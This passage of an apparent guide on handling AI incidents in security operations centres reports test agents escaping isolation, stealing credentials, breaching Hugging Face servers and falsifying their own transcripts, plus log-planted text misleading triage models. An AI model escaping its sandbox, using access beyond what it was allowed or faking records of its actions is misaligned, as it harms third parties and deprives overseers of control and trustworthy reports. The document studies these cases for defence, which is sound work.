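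OpenAI's account of the harm also changed. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that let someone into a system. In a later statement, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it said the model had retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI said both times that the model didn't reach individual patient records. If Services Australia had copied the first version into a register and closed the entry, it might never have replaced the exposed credentials.

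OpenAI's statement also covers events at three other Australian bodies, which would be hard to classify for an incident count. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public, so this could reasonably be recorded as a near miss. At the Victorian health department, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics and settings, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible. The public mapping tool of a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales returned internal settings and logs. Depending on the definition, OpenAI's agents caused between one and three incidents in Australia that month, plus one or two near misses.

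### The Hugging Face intrusion

The Hugging Face case has two detailed accounts, one from OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, and one from outside researchers. OpenAI's technical report describes a test of how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. They got out through an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of Hugging Face's live systems. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

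The two companies would have entered quite different dates for the same event.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 July, when agents entered its live systems | 8 July, when agents reached the internet |
| Discovery | By 13 July | 20 July |
| Containment | 13 July, when it cut off access | In stages from 20 July |
| Notification | 16 July, in a public disclosure | 20 July to Hugging Face, 21 July to the public |

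The 13 July date comes from Dubach, a blogger who summarises Hugging Face's own report. OpenAI's containment has no single date. The company stopped the test on 20 July and had reported all work with the affected model family shut down by 23 July, but then found another version of the model still in use on 29 July. Before entering a containment date, a SOC should check that no other copy of the AI system is running with the same permissions.

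Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could have identified the source of the attack from its own records alone. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the model behind them remained unknown. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own network, which at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. These matches are strong evidence because the two companies collected their evidence independently.

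OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning, and the staff who investigated linked it to the same type of test but said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, investigators found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the package service. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July. A day later, the agents reached the internet again by another route.

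Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several of these signs, and OpenAI concedes that some could have led to an earlier response. On 5 July, the investigators treated the event as a compromised server and repaired the server. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't appreciate at the time how significant the agents' communication with one another was. A register of near misses might have helped by listing all three warnings under the same AI system, because each could look like a separate technical problem when they were spread over different teams' tickets.

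### Reconstructing what the agents did

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. The three spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. It also openly discusses the weaknesses of its evidence, most of which a SOC will face too when reconstructing an AI agent's actions.

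OpenAI initially gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later, broader search for any agent that had used the message board produced 1,196. The second set was better evidence, because selecting transcripts by known signs of an attack tends to confirm what investigators already believe. To check how complete this set was, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts lacked small pieces, and some appeared to stop early.

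The transcripts also had only approximate start and end times, so the researchers had to estimate when each action happened. They checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. A SOC can easily avoid this problem by having its AI system record the time of every query and action from the beginning.

The agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, METR found entries that showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the examples it found were small experiments and easy to spot. Agents had also gained administrator access to the system holding the message board by 19 July, before OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

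Investigators shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of its actions if the agent could have changed that account. The logs of the systems it contacted are better evidence, as long as the agent had no control over them. For the SOC's own AI, this means storing a copy of each investigation trace somewhere the AI cannot write to.

The volume of text caused the most serious difficulty. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the researchers gave most of the reading to AI analysts, which were agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials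 to submit a change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR says it cannot exclude the possibility that the model misled the investigators, although it noticed no case of this. The choice was partly practical, because the work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR also says it could not have done a similar investigation in the time without AI. A SOC in the same position should at least use a different model from the one under investigation, and have people read the original records behind any finding that would change the register entry.

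METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the published version. METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where noted in its report. It didn't see OpenAI's report in advance or check the claims in it, and it focused on 7 to 13 July. The dates of the earlier warnings therefore come mainly from OpenAI's own account. Those dates are embarrassing to the company, which makes them more credible, but OpenAI may have left out other warnings.

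### Reporting outside the organisation

The most urgent report is the one to whoever was harmed. OpenAI sent its notice about the Medicare portal to an address where members of the public report security weaknesses, and nobody read it for a day and a half. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the incident for nine days. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better. For each important supplier and partner, a SOC should keep a contact that reaches someone on duty, and should telephone if nobody acknowledges the first message. It also needs to watch its own public inbox, since a warning about an outside agent may arrive there.

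Legal duties to report usually come from data protection and security laws that apply whether or not AI was involved. According to Arctic Wolf's press release, an AI agent that accessed personal information could raise questions under South Africa's existing breach notification rules. NIST's incident response guidance, revised in 2025, also covers security incidents of all kinds. A SOC can follow its process to handle an AI-linked incident, but the guidance doesn't include a test for deciding whether an incident is AI-linked.

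Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed the rules for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028, so Article 73 will have little practical effect before then.

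Even after those dates, the duty to report probably won't cover most alert triage. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but its introductory text excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. A product that also monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour is a less clear case, because the Act lists that use separately. The duty falls mainly on the company that provides the system. A SOC that only uses one should check whether its contract requires it to tell the vendor about incidents, and requires the vendor to tell it about incidents at other customers.

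Voluntary schemes are more relevant for now. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. The OECD distinguishes incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where it plausibly could have, and a SOC's near misses correspond roughly to hazards. The public AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and draws heavily on news reports, so it will contain few errors that a SOC found and fixed quietly. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, runs a scheme in which organisations can share anonymised accounts of AI incidents with one another. This suits a SOC better, since a public account of how its AI missed an attack could help other attackers.

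None of this is an established routine. Rao and colleagues list the lack of shared information about incidents among the obstacles to monitoring AI, and report that practitioners have repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Few SOCs could afford an outside investigation, but a colleague who had no part in choosing or configuring the AI could review the entry.

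### Why incident counts are not rates

According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which large developers' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. The count shows that such behaviour has happened many times, but not how likely an agent is to misbehave, because it doesn't include the number of agents that ran without incident. In the UK test described in Arctic Wolf's press release, the agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of more than 100 runs. That gives a rate somewhat under 10%, though only for that agent in that test.

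A SOC's register has the same limitation as METR's list. Suppose it contains three incidents involving the SOC's own AI in one quarter and six in the next, while the number of alerts the AI judged rose from 400,000 to 1.2 million. The count doubled, but the rate fell from 7.5 to 5 incidents per million alerts. For harmful actions, the right denominator is the number of actions the AI took. Intrusions by outside agents have no good denominator, because the SOC can't know how many agents tried and failed.

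Small counts also vary by chance. Even if the number of alerts had stayed the same and the AI had performed equally well in both quarters, there would have been about a 25% chance of at least six of the nine incidents falling in the second quarter. A manager who replaced the AI on that evidence could easily be reacting to chance.

The count also depends on how hard the SOC looks for incidents. If 40 occur in a year and the team finds a quarter of them, the register will list ten. If 30 occur the next year and better searches find 60% of them, it will list 18. Incidents would appear to have become much more common, although the real number had fallen by a quarter. Managers who reward teams for a low count will make the problem worse, since the easiest way to lower the count is to search less.

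Incident counts for recent periods are nearly always too low because some incidents haven't been discovered yet. At the end of July 2026, for example, a list of OpenAI's June incidents would have omitted the activity in Australia, which the company didn't find until August. The SOC should count incidents by the date they started, not the date it discovered them, and recalculate earlier quarters whenever it adds an old case. If it typically takes two months to discover an incident, it shouldn't compare the latest quarter with earlier ones, because the latest figures are still incomplete.

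## Correcting the system and checking the correction

Each entry in the incident register names a corrective action, and the cause of the error largely determines which action will work.

### Remedies and who approves them

The table gives the first remedy to try for each cause. The approvers listed are suggestions, since job titles vary, but nobody should approve a change they wrote.

| Cause | First remedy | Approver |
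|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Repair or add the log source | Owner of the logging platform |
| Poor search | Correct the query in code, or the search instructions in the prompt | Lead analyst |
| Misread evidence | Change the prompt, then consider another model or retraining | Lead analyst for a prompt, SOC manager for a model |
| Missing local context | Connect the staff directory, travel calendar or maintenance schedule | Owner of those records and the lead analyst |
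| Unsupported statement | Add a code check that rejects reasons with no match in the trace | Lead analyst |
| Planted text | Stop the AI from closing alerts that depend on the affected field | SOC manager |

Sometimes the detection rule is at fault. If a rule raises thousands of similar harmless alerts, narrowing it may be better than having the AI close them all. The lead detection engineer and an analyst should approve that change together, because a review of closed alerts can't find an attack that no longer raises one.

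Removing the AI's authority is the quickest remedy, and it can protect the SOC while the team works on a slower one. In the invented payroll case, the team could immediately stop the AI from closing login alerts after an empty search, then take a week to correct the account-name lookup.

A fixed rule can also determine an outcome in place of the model. Morton's *Train, triage, repeat* describes a phishing triage system at the security company Red Canary that runs a rules engine before its AI classifier. Any rule that matches an email determines the outcome. Red Canary adjusts the rules for each customer and can add one when it learns of a new phishing campaign. A rule gives the same answer every time, so it is easier to test than a new prompt.

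Prompts are so easy to change that a team may forget to control them. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe an AI assistant they built during 14 months in a university SOC. Analysts kept several named versions of its prompt and switched between them, and anyone who had not written one used a shared default. Analysts reused the assistant's output in more than 90% of closing reports, and those who shaped its behaviour more grew more comfortable trusting it, but neither result measures accuracy. Letting analysts change the prompts carried little risk because the assistant could only read data and an analyst still closed every ticket, so a bad run wasted only that investigation. Where the AI closes alerts itself, one prompt edit can affect thousands of closures, so each edit needs an approver and a test.

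### Building a regression set

A regression set is a collection of cases with known answers that the team reruns before every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes combining core tasks with past failures and rerunning them whenever the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval method or the underlying documents change. The team checks the outputs for new errors, allowing for differences in wording, then accepts the change or rolls it back.

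For alert triage, the test set should contain past missed attacks, past false alarms, and ordinary cases that the AI classified correctly. A system that escalated everything would catch every past missed attack, so only the harmless cases would show that it escalates too much.

Each case needs a copy of the surrounding logs as well as the investigation trace, because a corrected system will run searches that the old one didn't. In the payroll case, the corrected system can find the missing records only if the team copied the logs before they expired.

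Past errors can look fixed when nothing has changed. Suppose the test set includes 50 attacks that the AI missed, all of a kind it misses half the time. The same system would catch about 25 of them on a rerun. The team should run the old and new versions on the same cases, several times each, to avoid crediting a new prompt with this apparent improvement.

It can then count the cases on which the two versions differ. Tsegai and colleagues compared their triage approaches this way, using McNemar's test. Suppose that in a set of 200 attacks, the old version misses 30 and the new one misses 22. The new version catches 14 that the old one missed but misses six that the old one caught. If the versions were equally good, each of these 20 cases would be equally likely to favor either version, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would happen about 12% of the time. A split at least as uneven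 as 14 to 2 would happen 0.4% of the time. Whatever the result, someone should read the new misses, because they may share a cause that the change introduced.

The overall score can also hide a decline in one kind of alert. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on regression testing for language-model systems, takes up the argument that testers should judge groups of similar cases, because a single case is too unreliable and an overall score is too coarse. If the AI used to miss two of 40 cloud attacks and now misses ten, the team should reject the change, even if better results on phishing keep the overall score steady.

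Providers can change a model without warning. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have silently changed the model, although ordinary variation in the model's output could also explain the failure. Model upgrades also changed the output format, for instance by adding explanations to what should have been only code. A SOC should therefore rerun its test set even when nobody has announced a change, and should check that its other software can still read the verdicts.

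### Holding some cases back

If engineers adjust a prompt until it passes every case they can see, the score on those cases no longer predicts how the AI will handle new ones. Part of the regression set should stay hidden from them until they have finished. All alerts from one incident should be kept together in either the hidden part or the visible part, or the engineers may tune the system on one alert and test it on a near copy.

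A hidden set also becomes less reliable when engineers reuse it to compare prompts. Suppose they test 20 prompts, each with a true miss rate of 20%, on the same 100 hidden attacks. If the prompts err independently, the best one will typically miss only 12 or 13 attacks by luck. The team should test only one final candidate on the hidden set and regularly replace old cases with newly reviewed ones.

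Holding back whole types of attack also helps. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a single-author study of a simulated environment, Canale (2026) found that the detection system caught 113 of 128 attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks of types written afterwards. The later types may also have been harder to detect, but a test that used only the first group would have given a detection rate of 88% and missed the 17% rate on the later types.

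Canale also describes a nightly regression test that fails if any headline result is more than three standard deviations worse than its average over ten earlier runs. One fresh run passed on every measure, but Canale doesn't report trying the test on a deliberately broken system. The test's limits may also be too loose. For one system, the average share of attacks found was 0.76 ± 0.04, so if 0.04 is a standard deviation, the share could fall to 0.64 without failing the test. Such a test is better at catching sudden breakdowns than gradual decline.

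### Why a change needs two results

After every change, the team should report both the miss rate and the number of alerts sent to analysts. The redesign tested on ALERT-BENCH, for example, cut the miss rate to 3.1% but escalated more alerts than any of the original approaches.

In the earlier example of 100,000 alerts, the AI caught 60 of 100 attacks and sent 1,060 alerts to analysts. A more cautious prompt might catch 90 attacks but raise 5,000 false alarms, so analysts would receive 5,090 alerts. If they had time for only 2,000 and opened them in no particular order, they would see about 35 of the attacks. The AI's miss rate would fall from 40% to 10%, but the SOC would find fewer attacks than before.

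A single accuracy figure can't replace separate rates for missed attacks and false alarms. Morton reports Red Canary's own figure of 94% accuracy for its system. Customers could have very different experiences with two systems that are both 94% accurate. If 20% of reported emails were malicious, one system could reach that figure by missing 30% of the attacks and raising no false alarms, and another by catching every attack and wrongly flagging 7.5% of the harmless emails.

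### How analyst feedback changes a commercial product

When an analyst corrects Microsoft's triage agent on an email alert, the analyst's written reason goes only into an audit record by default. To teach the agent, the analyst has to select a separate option and ask the agent to evaluate the feedback. The agent then turns the feedback into a lesson, which the analyst can read before saving. If a similar email arrives later, the agent uses the lesson as supporting evidence. An analyst can use each alert to teach the agent only once.

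The evaluation checks whether the feedback is relevant and whether it conflicts with earlier feedback. Microsoft doesn't describe a step that reruns past cases, so feedback can pass both checks and still cause missed attacks. Microsoft's examples of poor feedback include a rule that emails with a positive tone in the subject line are legitimate, which an attacker can easily exploit by writing a cheerful subject line. Another, that mass internal emails with attachments are phishing, could flag too many emails as malicious.

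Security teams therefore need a way to remove wrong feedback. The agent's feedback page lists every lesson with its author, date, original wording and status, which is "in use", "conflict" or "not in use". Rejecting a lesson stops the agent from using it, but only a Security Administrator can do that. Analysts need lesser permissions to teach the agent, so adding a lesson is easier than removing one. The conflict check also favours the earlier lesson. If that lesson is wrong, an analyst who tries to teach the correct one will get a conflict message and may have to wait for an administrator to reject the first.

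Rejecting a lesson affects only the agent's future decisions, so the SOC should also find similar emails that the agent closed while the lesson was in use and recheck them. It should export the lessons before removing the agent, because removal deletes all feedback. The SOC will also need to keep its own error counts, because Microsoft lists only daily activity, average triage time and computing capacity used as performance measures.

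Other research supports strict control over what an agent remembers. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested different rules for storing past work in a driving agent's memory. With loose rules, errors spread to later tasks and the agent fell further behind a version with an error-free memory. With a strict rule, it started more slowly but overtook the error-free version after about 2,000 tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that writes new memories from its own work can carry old errors into them. Microsoft's lessons come from analysts, which reduces that risk, but an analyst who has accepted a wrong verdict may still teach it back to the agent.

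### What Canale's simulation found

Canale modelled the simulated company on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure. The simulation included 200 employees, 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. One attack could raise several alerts, and Canale counted it as erased only if the model left none of them for analysts.

In the first triage experiment, the detection stage found 39 of 73 attacks, and the model then judged the alerts. In the last row, a fixed rule let the smaller model close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection system's risk score was below 0.9.

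| Triage | False alarms a day | Attack alerts closed | Attacks erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | None | None |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite with fixed rule | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |

The two models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also 31% to 44% of the attacks that had reached them. When Canale withheld local context about employees' roles, working hours and devices, the smaller model left 21% of all attacks for analysts, down from 30%, with no change in false alarms.

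Canale then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to triage alerts. After supervised training on labelled examples, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of types it had never seen. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, raised that share in all six runs, to between 43% and 86%. A second round of supervised training instead lowered it to 13%.

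The reward may explain the result. Closing a harmless alert earned 1 point and closing an attack lost 1, while sending an attack for review earned 0.5 and sending a harmless alert for review earned nothing. If the probability of an attack is *p*, the expected score is 1 − 2*p* for closing and 0.5*p* for review, so closing scores higher on average whenever *p* is below 40%. That is far above the 9% threshold in the earlier example, where a missed attack was ten times as harmful as a false alarm. But when Canale raised the penalty for closing an attack to 5 points, closures of unseen attack types fell in one run and rose slightly in another, so the explanation remains unproven.

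The six runs also provide weaker evidence than six independent runs would, because they all started from the same model and used the same 83 test alerts. Of those alerts, 56 involved a single type of attack, the misuse of emergency access. In a separate run whose training covered all attack types, reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%. The safest conclusion is that a SOC should test a retrained model on attack types left out of its training, whichever training method was used.

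The final experiment placed Gemini 4 at the end of a complete system. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more, along with some rare and severe ones, went to analysts automatically. The model could close other alerts only with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. Across three simulated worlds, the detection stage found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts automatically and 25 depended on the model's decision. Gemini 4 caused none of the 25 to be missed and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

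With only 25 attacks, that result is compatible with a true erasure rate of up to about 11%. Canale generated three new worlds after fixing the design, and in these the model erased four of the 128 attacks that the detection stage had found. In both sets of worlds, the detection stage missed over 80 attacks, so the model never judged them.

The policy accounts for only part of the improvement. Without its limits on closing alerts, Gemini 4 would have kept four attacks in the first three worlds from reaching analysts. Better input seems to have mattered more. In one world, 67% of attacks reached analysts when the detection stage linked evidence across related accounts and machines, compared with 37% when it used a simpler method. Linking gave many attacks several alerts, so an attack could still reach analysts even if the model wrongly closed one of them.

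A limit based on the model's own confidence can also fail completely. Canale's small models gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer because all their training examples used that number, so the limit never stopped them. The version with one round of supervised training erased 15 of the 25 attacks. Attackers can also mislead a model through text they write into logs, which is another reason to base the model's authority on facts it can't influence.

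Canale has published the code and results, so others can check the calculations. The simulation had unusually complete logs and dozens of attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would face. On one set of real login records, with a limit of 100 false alarms a day, the detection methods found the simulated intruders only once. The study can help a SOC choose what to test, but its percentages don't predict how an AI system will perform in a real SOC.

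### Widening, narrowing and suspending authority

A SOC should set the AI's authority separately for each class of alert and change it one step at a time. The AI might start by only recommending verdicts, then close alerts once an analyst approves, and finally close them without approval. The thresholds below are invented, and each SOC should write down its own before it sees any results.

| Change | Trigger | Who decides |
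|---|---|---|
| Widen by one step | The miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, analysts can handle the escalations, and the hidden cases reveal no new fault | SOC manager |
| Narrow by one step | Reviewers confirm two missed attacks with the same cause, or escalations exceed capacity for a week | Lead analyst |
| Suspend | The AI misses an attack on a critical system, an essential log source fails, or the model changes without a test | Shift lead, immediately |

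The first rule requires more evidence than a few good weeks can provide. The AI would have to catch all of 59 seeded attacks, or all but one of 93, to show that its miss rate is below 5%. The team should choose the number of attacks in advance and use types that the class is likely to include. Narrowing requires much less proof because a mistaken restriction takes up some of the analysts' time, while a mistaken extension could let attackers in.

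A SOC should decide separately whether an AI may act on alerts and whether it may close them. When Canale simulated responses, people who reviewed every alert contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. Letting the AI isolate accounts and machines cut the median time to 8.9 minutes and the number of reviews from 76 to six a day, but this approach contained only 17 attacks. Two of the AI's 16 daily actions affected harmless activity. A SOC might therefore let the AI isolate an ordinary laptop, which is easy to reconnect, but require approval before it isolates a hospital server.

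The SOC has to be able to suspend the AI in practice. If the AI closes 9,000 alerts a day, analysts would need 1,500 hours to judge each day's alerts at ten minutes each. The SOC should therefore keep the last version that passed its tests ready to restore, suspend only the affected class of alerts where it can, and decide which alerts analysts will take first. Someone on duty also has to be able to stop the system. Microsoft lets customers switch individual alert types on and off, but pausing the whole agent requires the Security Administrator role, which a night shift lead may not have.

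Once someone has fixed the fault, the AI should pass the regression set, including the hidden cases, before it regains any authority. It should then restart one step below its old level, with extra reviews, and regain that level under the same rule as before.

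## Deciding how often to review

The longer a SOC waits between reviews, the more mistakes its AI can make before anyone notices a fault. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) therefore recommends designing monitoring to keep the mean time to detection short, and monitoring riskier systems more often. But a team with a fixed number of hours can review more often only by checking fewer cases each time, which makes each review more likely to miss the fault.

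### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Suppose a team reviews its AI every *T* days, and a fault starts at a random moment between two reviews. The next review is on average T/2 days away. If each review has a chance *b* of revealing the fault, the team needs 1/b reviews on average, and each one after the first adds another *T* days:

mean detection delay = T/2 + T(1/b − 1) = T(1/b − 1/2)

The formula assumes that the fault starts suddenly and stays equally bad, that reviews succeed or fail independently, and that a review takes no time. It also assumes that each sample contains only closures made after the fault began, which is often untrue.

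If a fault makes a share *p* of closures wrong, and a single error is enough to reveal it, a random sample of *n* closures will catch the fault with probability b = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses the same formula to plan quarterly audits of research done by AI. At a failure rate of 5%, auditors need 14 audits for a 50% chance of finding at least one failure, 45 for 90% and 90 for 99%. Even with 90 audits a quarter, the mean delay before detection would be about 46 days, because a fault that starts at a random time waits an average of half a quarter for the next round of audits.

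### Daily or weekly reviews with the same labour

Suppose an AI system closes 1,000 alerts a day and a fault makes 20 of those closures (2%) wrong. The team can review 20 closures every day or 140 once a week. A daily sample has a 33% chance of including an error, so the team takes an average of 1/0.33 − 1/2, or about 2.5 days, to find one, during which the AI wrongly closes about 50 alerts. A weekly sample has a 94% chance, but the average delay is about 3.9 days, during which the AI wrongly closes about 79 alerts.

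Daily review matters most for severe faults and makes almost no difference for rare errors:

| Closures the fault makes wrong | Daily: mean delay | Daily: wrong closures | Weekly: mean delay | Weekly: wrong closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 days | 64 | 3.5 days | 350 |
| 2% | 2.5 days | 50 | 3.9 days | 79 |
| 0.5% | 10.0 days | 50 | 10.4 days | 52 |
| 0.1% | 50.0 days | 50 | 50.1 days | 50 |

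Both schedules review one closure in 50, so on average the AI makes 50 wrong closures for each one that reaches a reviewer. When errors are rare, most of the delay in finding one comes from waiting for one to appear in a sample. Only more reviews or better-targeted ones can shorten that wait.

The comparison makes weekly review look better than it is, because a week's sample can include many cases from before the fault. If the fault began on Thursday and the team draws its 140 cases from the whole week, most of the sample predates it. Accounting for this raises the mean delay for the 2% fault to about 3.0 days with daily reviews and 6.0 days with weekly ones. *Should Observations be Grouped for Effective Monitoring of Multivariate Process Variability?* (2019) handles the same problem by adding half a group to the delay for a fault that starts exactly at the beginning of a group. For weekly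 reviews that would give 10.9 days, which is right only if a sample that mixes cases from before and after the fault never reveals it. A weekly reviewer can avoid most of the extra delay by sampling the latest day's closures more heavily and weighting the results to keep the overall error rate correct.

Reviewers who miss errors also lengthen the delay. If they recognise only 70% of the wrong closures they see, the 2% fault looks like a 1.4% fault, and the delay with daily reviews rises from 2.5 to 3.6 days. If they can't recognise the fault at all, *b* is zero and they won't find it however often they review.

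### When some errors are normal

A single error can signal a fault only if the AI normally makes none. Suppose 1% of closures usually contain an error, and a fault raises this to 3%. A daily sample of 20 would include at least one error on 18% of normal days, so the team would investigate a false alarm every five or six days.

The team could wait for two errors in a daily sample, or four in a weekly one, before raising an alarm. The mean delay is about eight days either way, but false alarms come every 59 days with daily samples and every 133 with weekly samples. Weekly review now looks better, though its delay rises to about 11 days if the sample covers the whole week.

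A SOC can review every day but pool the results over a longer period before judging them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes how an online platform estimates the share of content that breaks its rules. It combines daily samples into weekly windows when violations are very rare, because the daily estimates are too uncertain.

### When the harm takes only hours

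Reviewing more often limits how many attacks a fault affects, but it rarely stops the attack behind any one wrong closure. Suppose an attacker needs four hours after the closure to steal data, and reviewers sample 2% of closures. With daily reviews, the next review has a one in six chance of falling within those four hours, so reviewers would catch about one such attack in 300 in time. Hourly reviews with the same total labour would still examine only 2% of closures.

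Alerts of this kind need a control that works before or during closure, such as approval by an analyst or a code check on every case. A temporary restriction can also give the SOC more time to investigate. In an interview with PCQuest, Aaron Bugal, a field security chief at Sophos, says that a SOC can stop a suspicious process from moving between systems, or a user from opening more sessions, before the investigation is complete. Such a restriction may interrupt legitimate work, but the SOC can lift it.

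### Control charts and their limits

A control chart plots the error rate of each sample against the long-run average and marks how far normal variation should take it. For an average error rate *p* and samples of *n* cases, the usual limits are

p ± 3 √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error of the sample's error rate. The software manual *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)* uses three standard errors by default. NCSS's *P Charts* says users typically estimate *p* from an initial series of samples. A SOC should take those samples from a period it has examined closely, because if the AI was already faulty, the fault will become part of the chart's baseline.

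With an average error rate of 4% and weekly samples of 140, the upper limit is about 9.0%, so the team would investigate if a weekly sample contained 13 or more errors. The lower limit is −1.0%, and an error rate can't be negative, so the chart can't signal an improvement.

The chart works badly when errors are rare. For an error rate of 0.1% and samples of 20, the upper limit is 2.2%, but a single error is already 5% of the sample. The chart would therefore signal at every error, or about once every 50 days even if the error rate hadn't changed. With normally distributed data, three-sigma limits give one false alarm in about 370 points, according to *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010). SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for p and np Control Charts* (2008) warns that the standard equations aren't valid for such small samples. *Synthetic-Type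 Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* lists the same faults in processes with very few defects: meaningless limits, extra false alarms and missed improvements.

### Adding up the evidence

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries evidence from one review to the next instead of judging each sample alone. The simplest kind is a running total of observed errors minus expected errors, which *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes for clinical outcomes. If 1% of closures normally contain an error and reviewers find nine in 500, the total is 9 − 5 = +4. Charting the total makes a trend easy to see, but the chart has no threshold for when to act.

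Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, use a version that does have one. After review *t*, the sum is

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + W_t)

where the weight W_t is ln(c_A/c₀) if the reviewer finds an error and ln((1 − c_A)/(1 − c₀)) if not. Here c₀ is the normal error rate and c_A is the lowest rate that the team considers unacceptable. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long good period doesn't build up credit that could hide a later fault.

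With a normal rate of 1% and an unacceptable rate of 3%, each error adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the score and each correct closure subtracts 0.020, so about 54 correct closures cancel one error. If the team sets the alarm limit at 2.25 and the score starts at zero, two errors can't set off the alarm, but a third does if there are no more than 51 correct closures between the first error and the third.

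The table compares this method with the fixed samples for the same fault. It counts reviews from the start of a sample, so the weekly figures assume the whole sample dates from after the fault.

| Alarm rule | Reviews needed to detect the fault (mean) | Reviews between false alarms (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more errors in a sample of 20 | 167 | 1,190 |
| CUSUM with limit 2.25 | About 140 | About 1,200 |
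| 4 or more errors in a sample of 140 | 230 | 2,650 |
| CUSUM with limit 3 | About 190 | About 2,800 |

The CUSUM finds the fault with nearly a fifth fewer reviews and about the same number of false alarms. This gain is useful because the only extra work is a spreadsheet column.

To choose the limit, Hubig and colleagues simulate many sequences of results at the normal error rate, record the highest sum in each, and set the limit so that only the chosen share of sequences would exceed it. A SOC can do the same with its own number of reviews. But in their simulations, most charts had a low chance of detecting a decline, particularly for small hospitals, which they modelled as having seven relevant cases a year. For one rare complication, a single occurrence triggered an alarm in these hospitals, so about 15% of the charts gave a false alarm. A SOC that keeps a separate CUSUM for every customer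 or alert type may have similarly few reviews for each.

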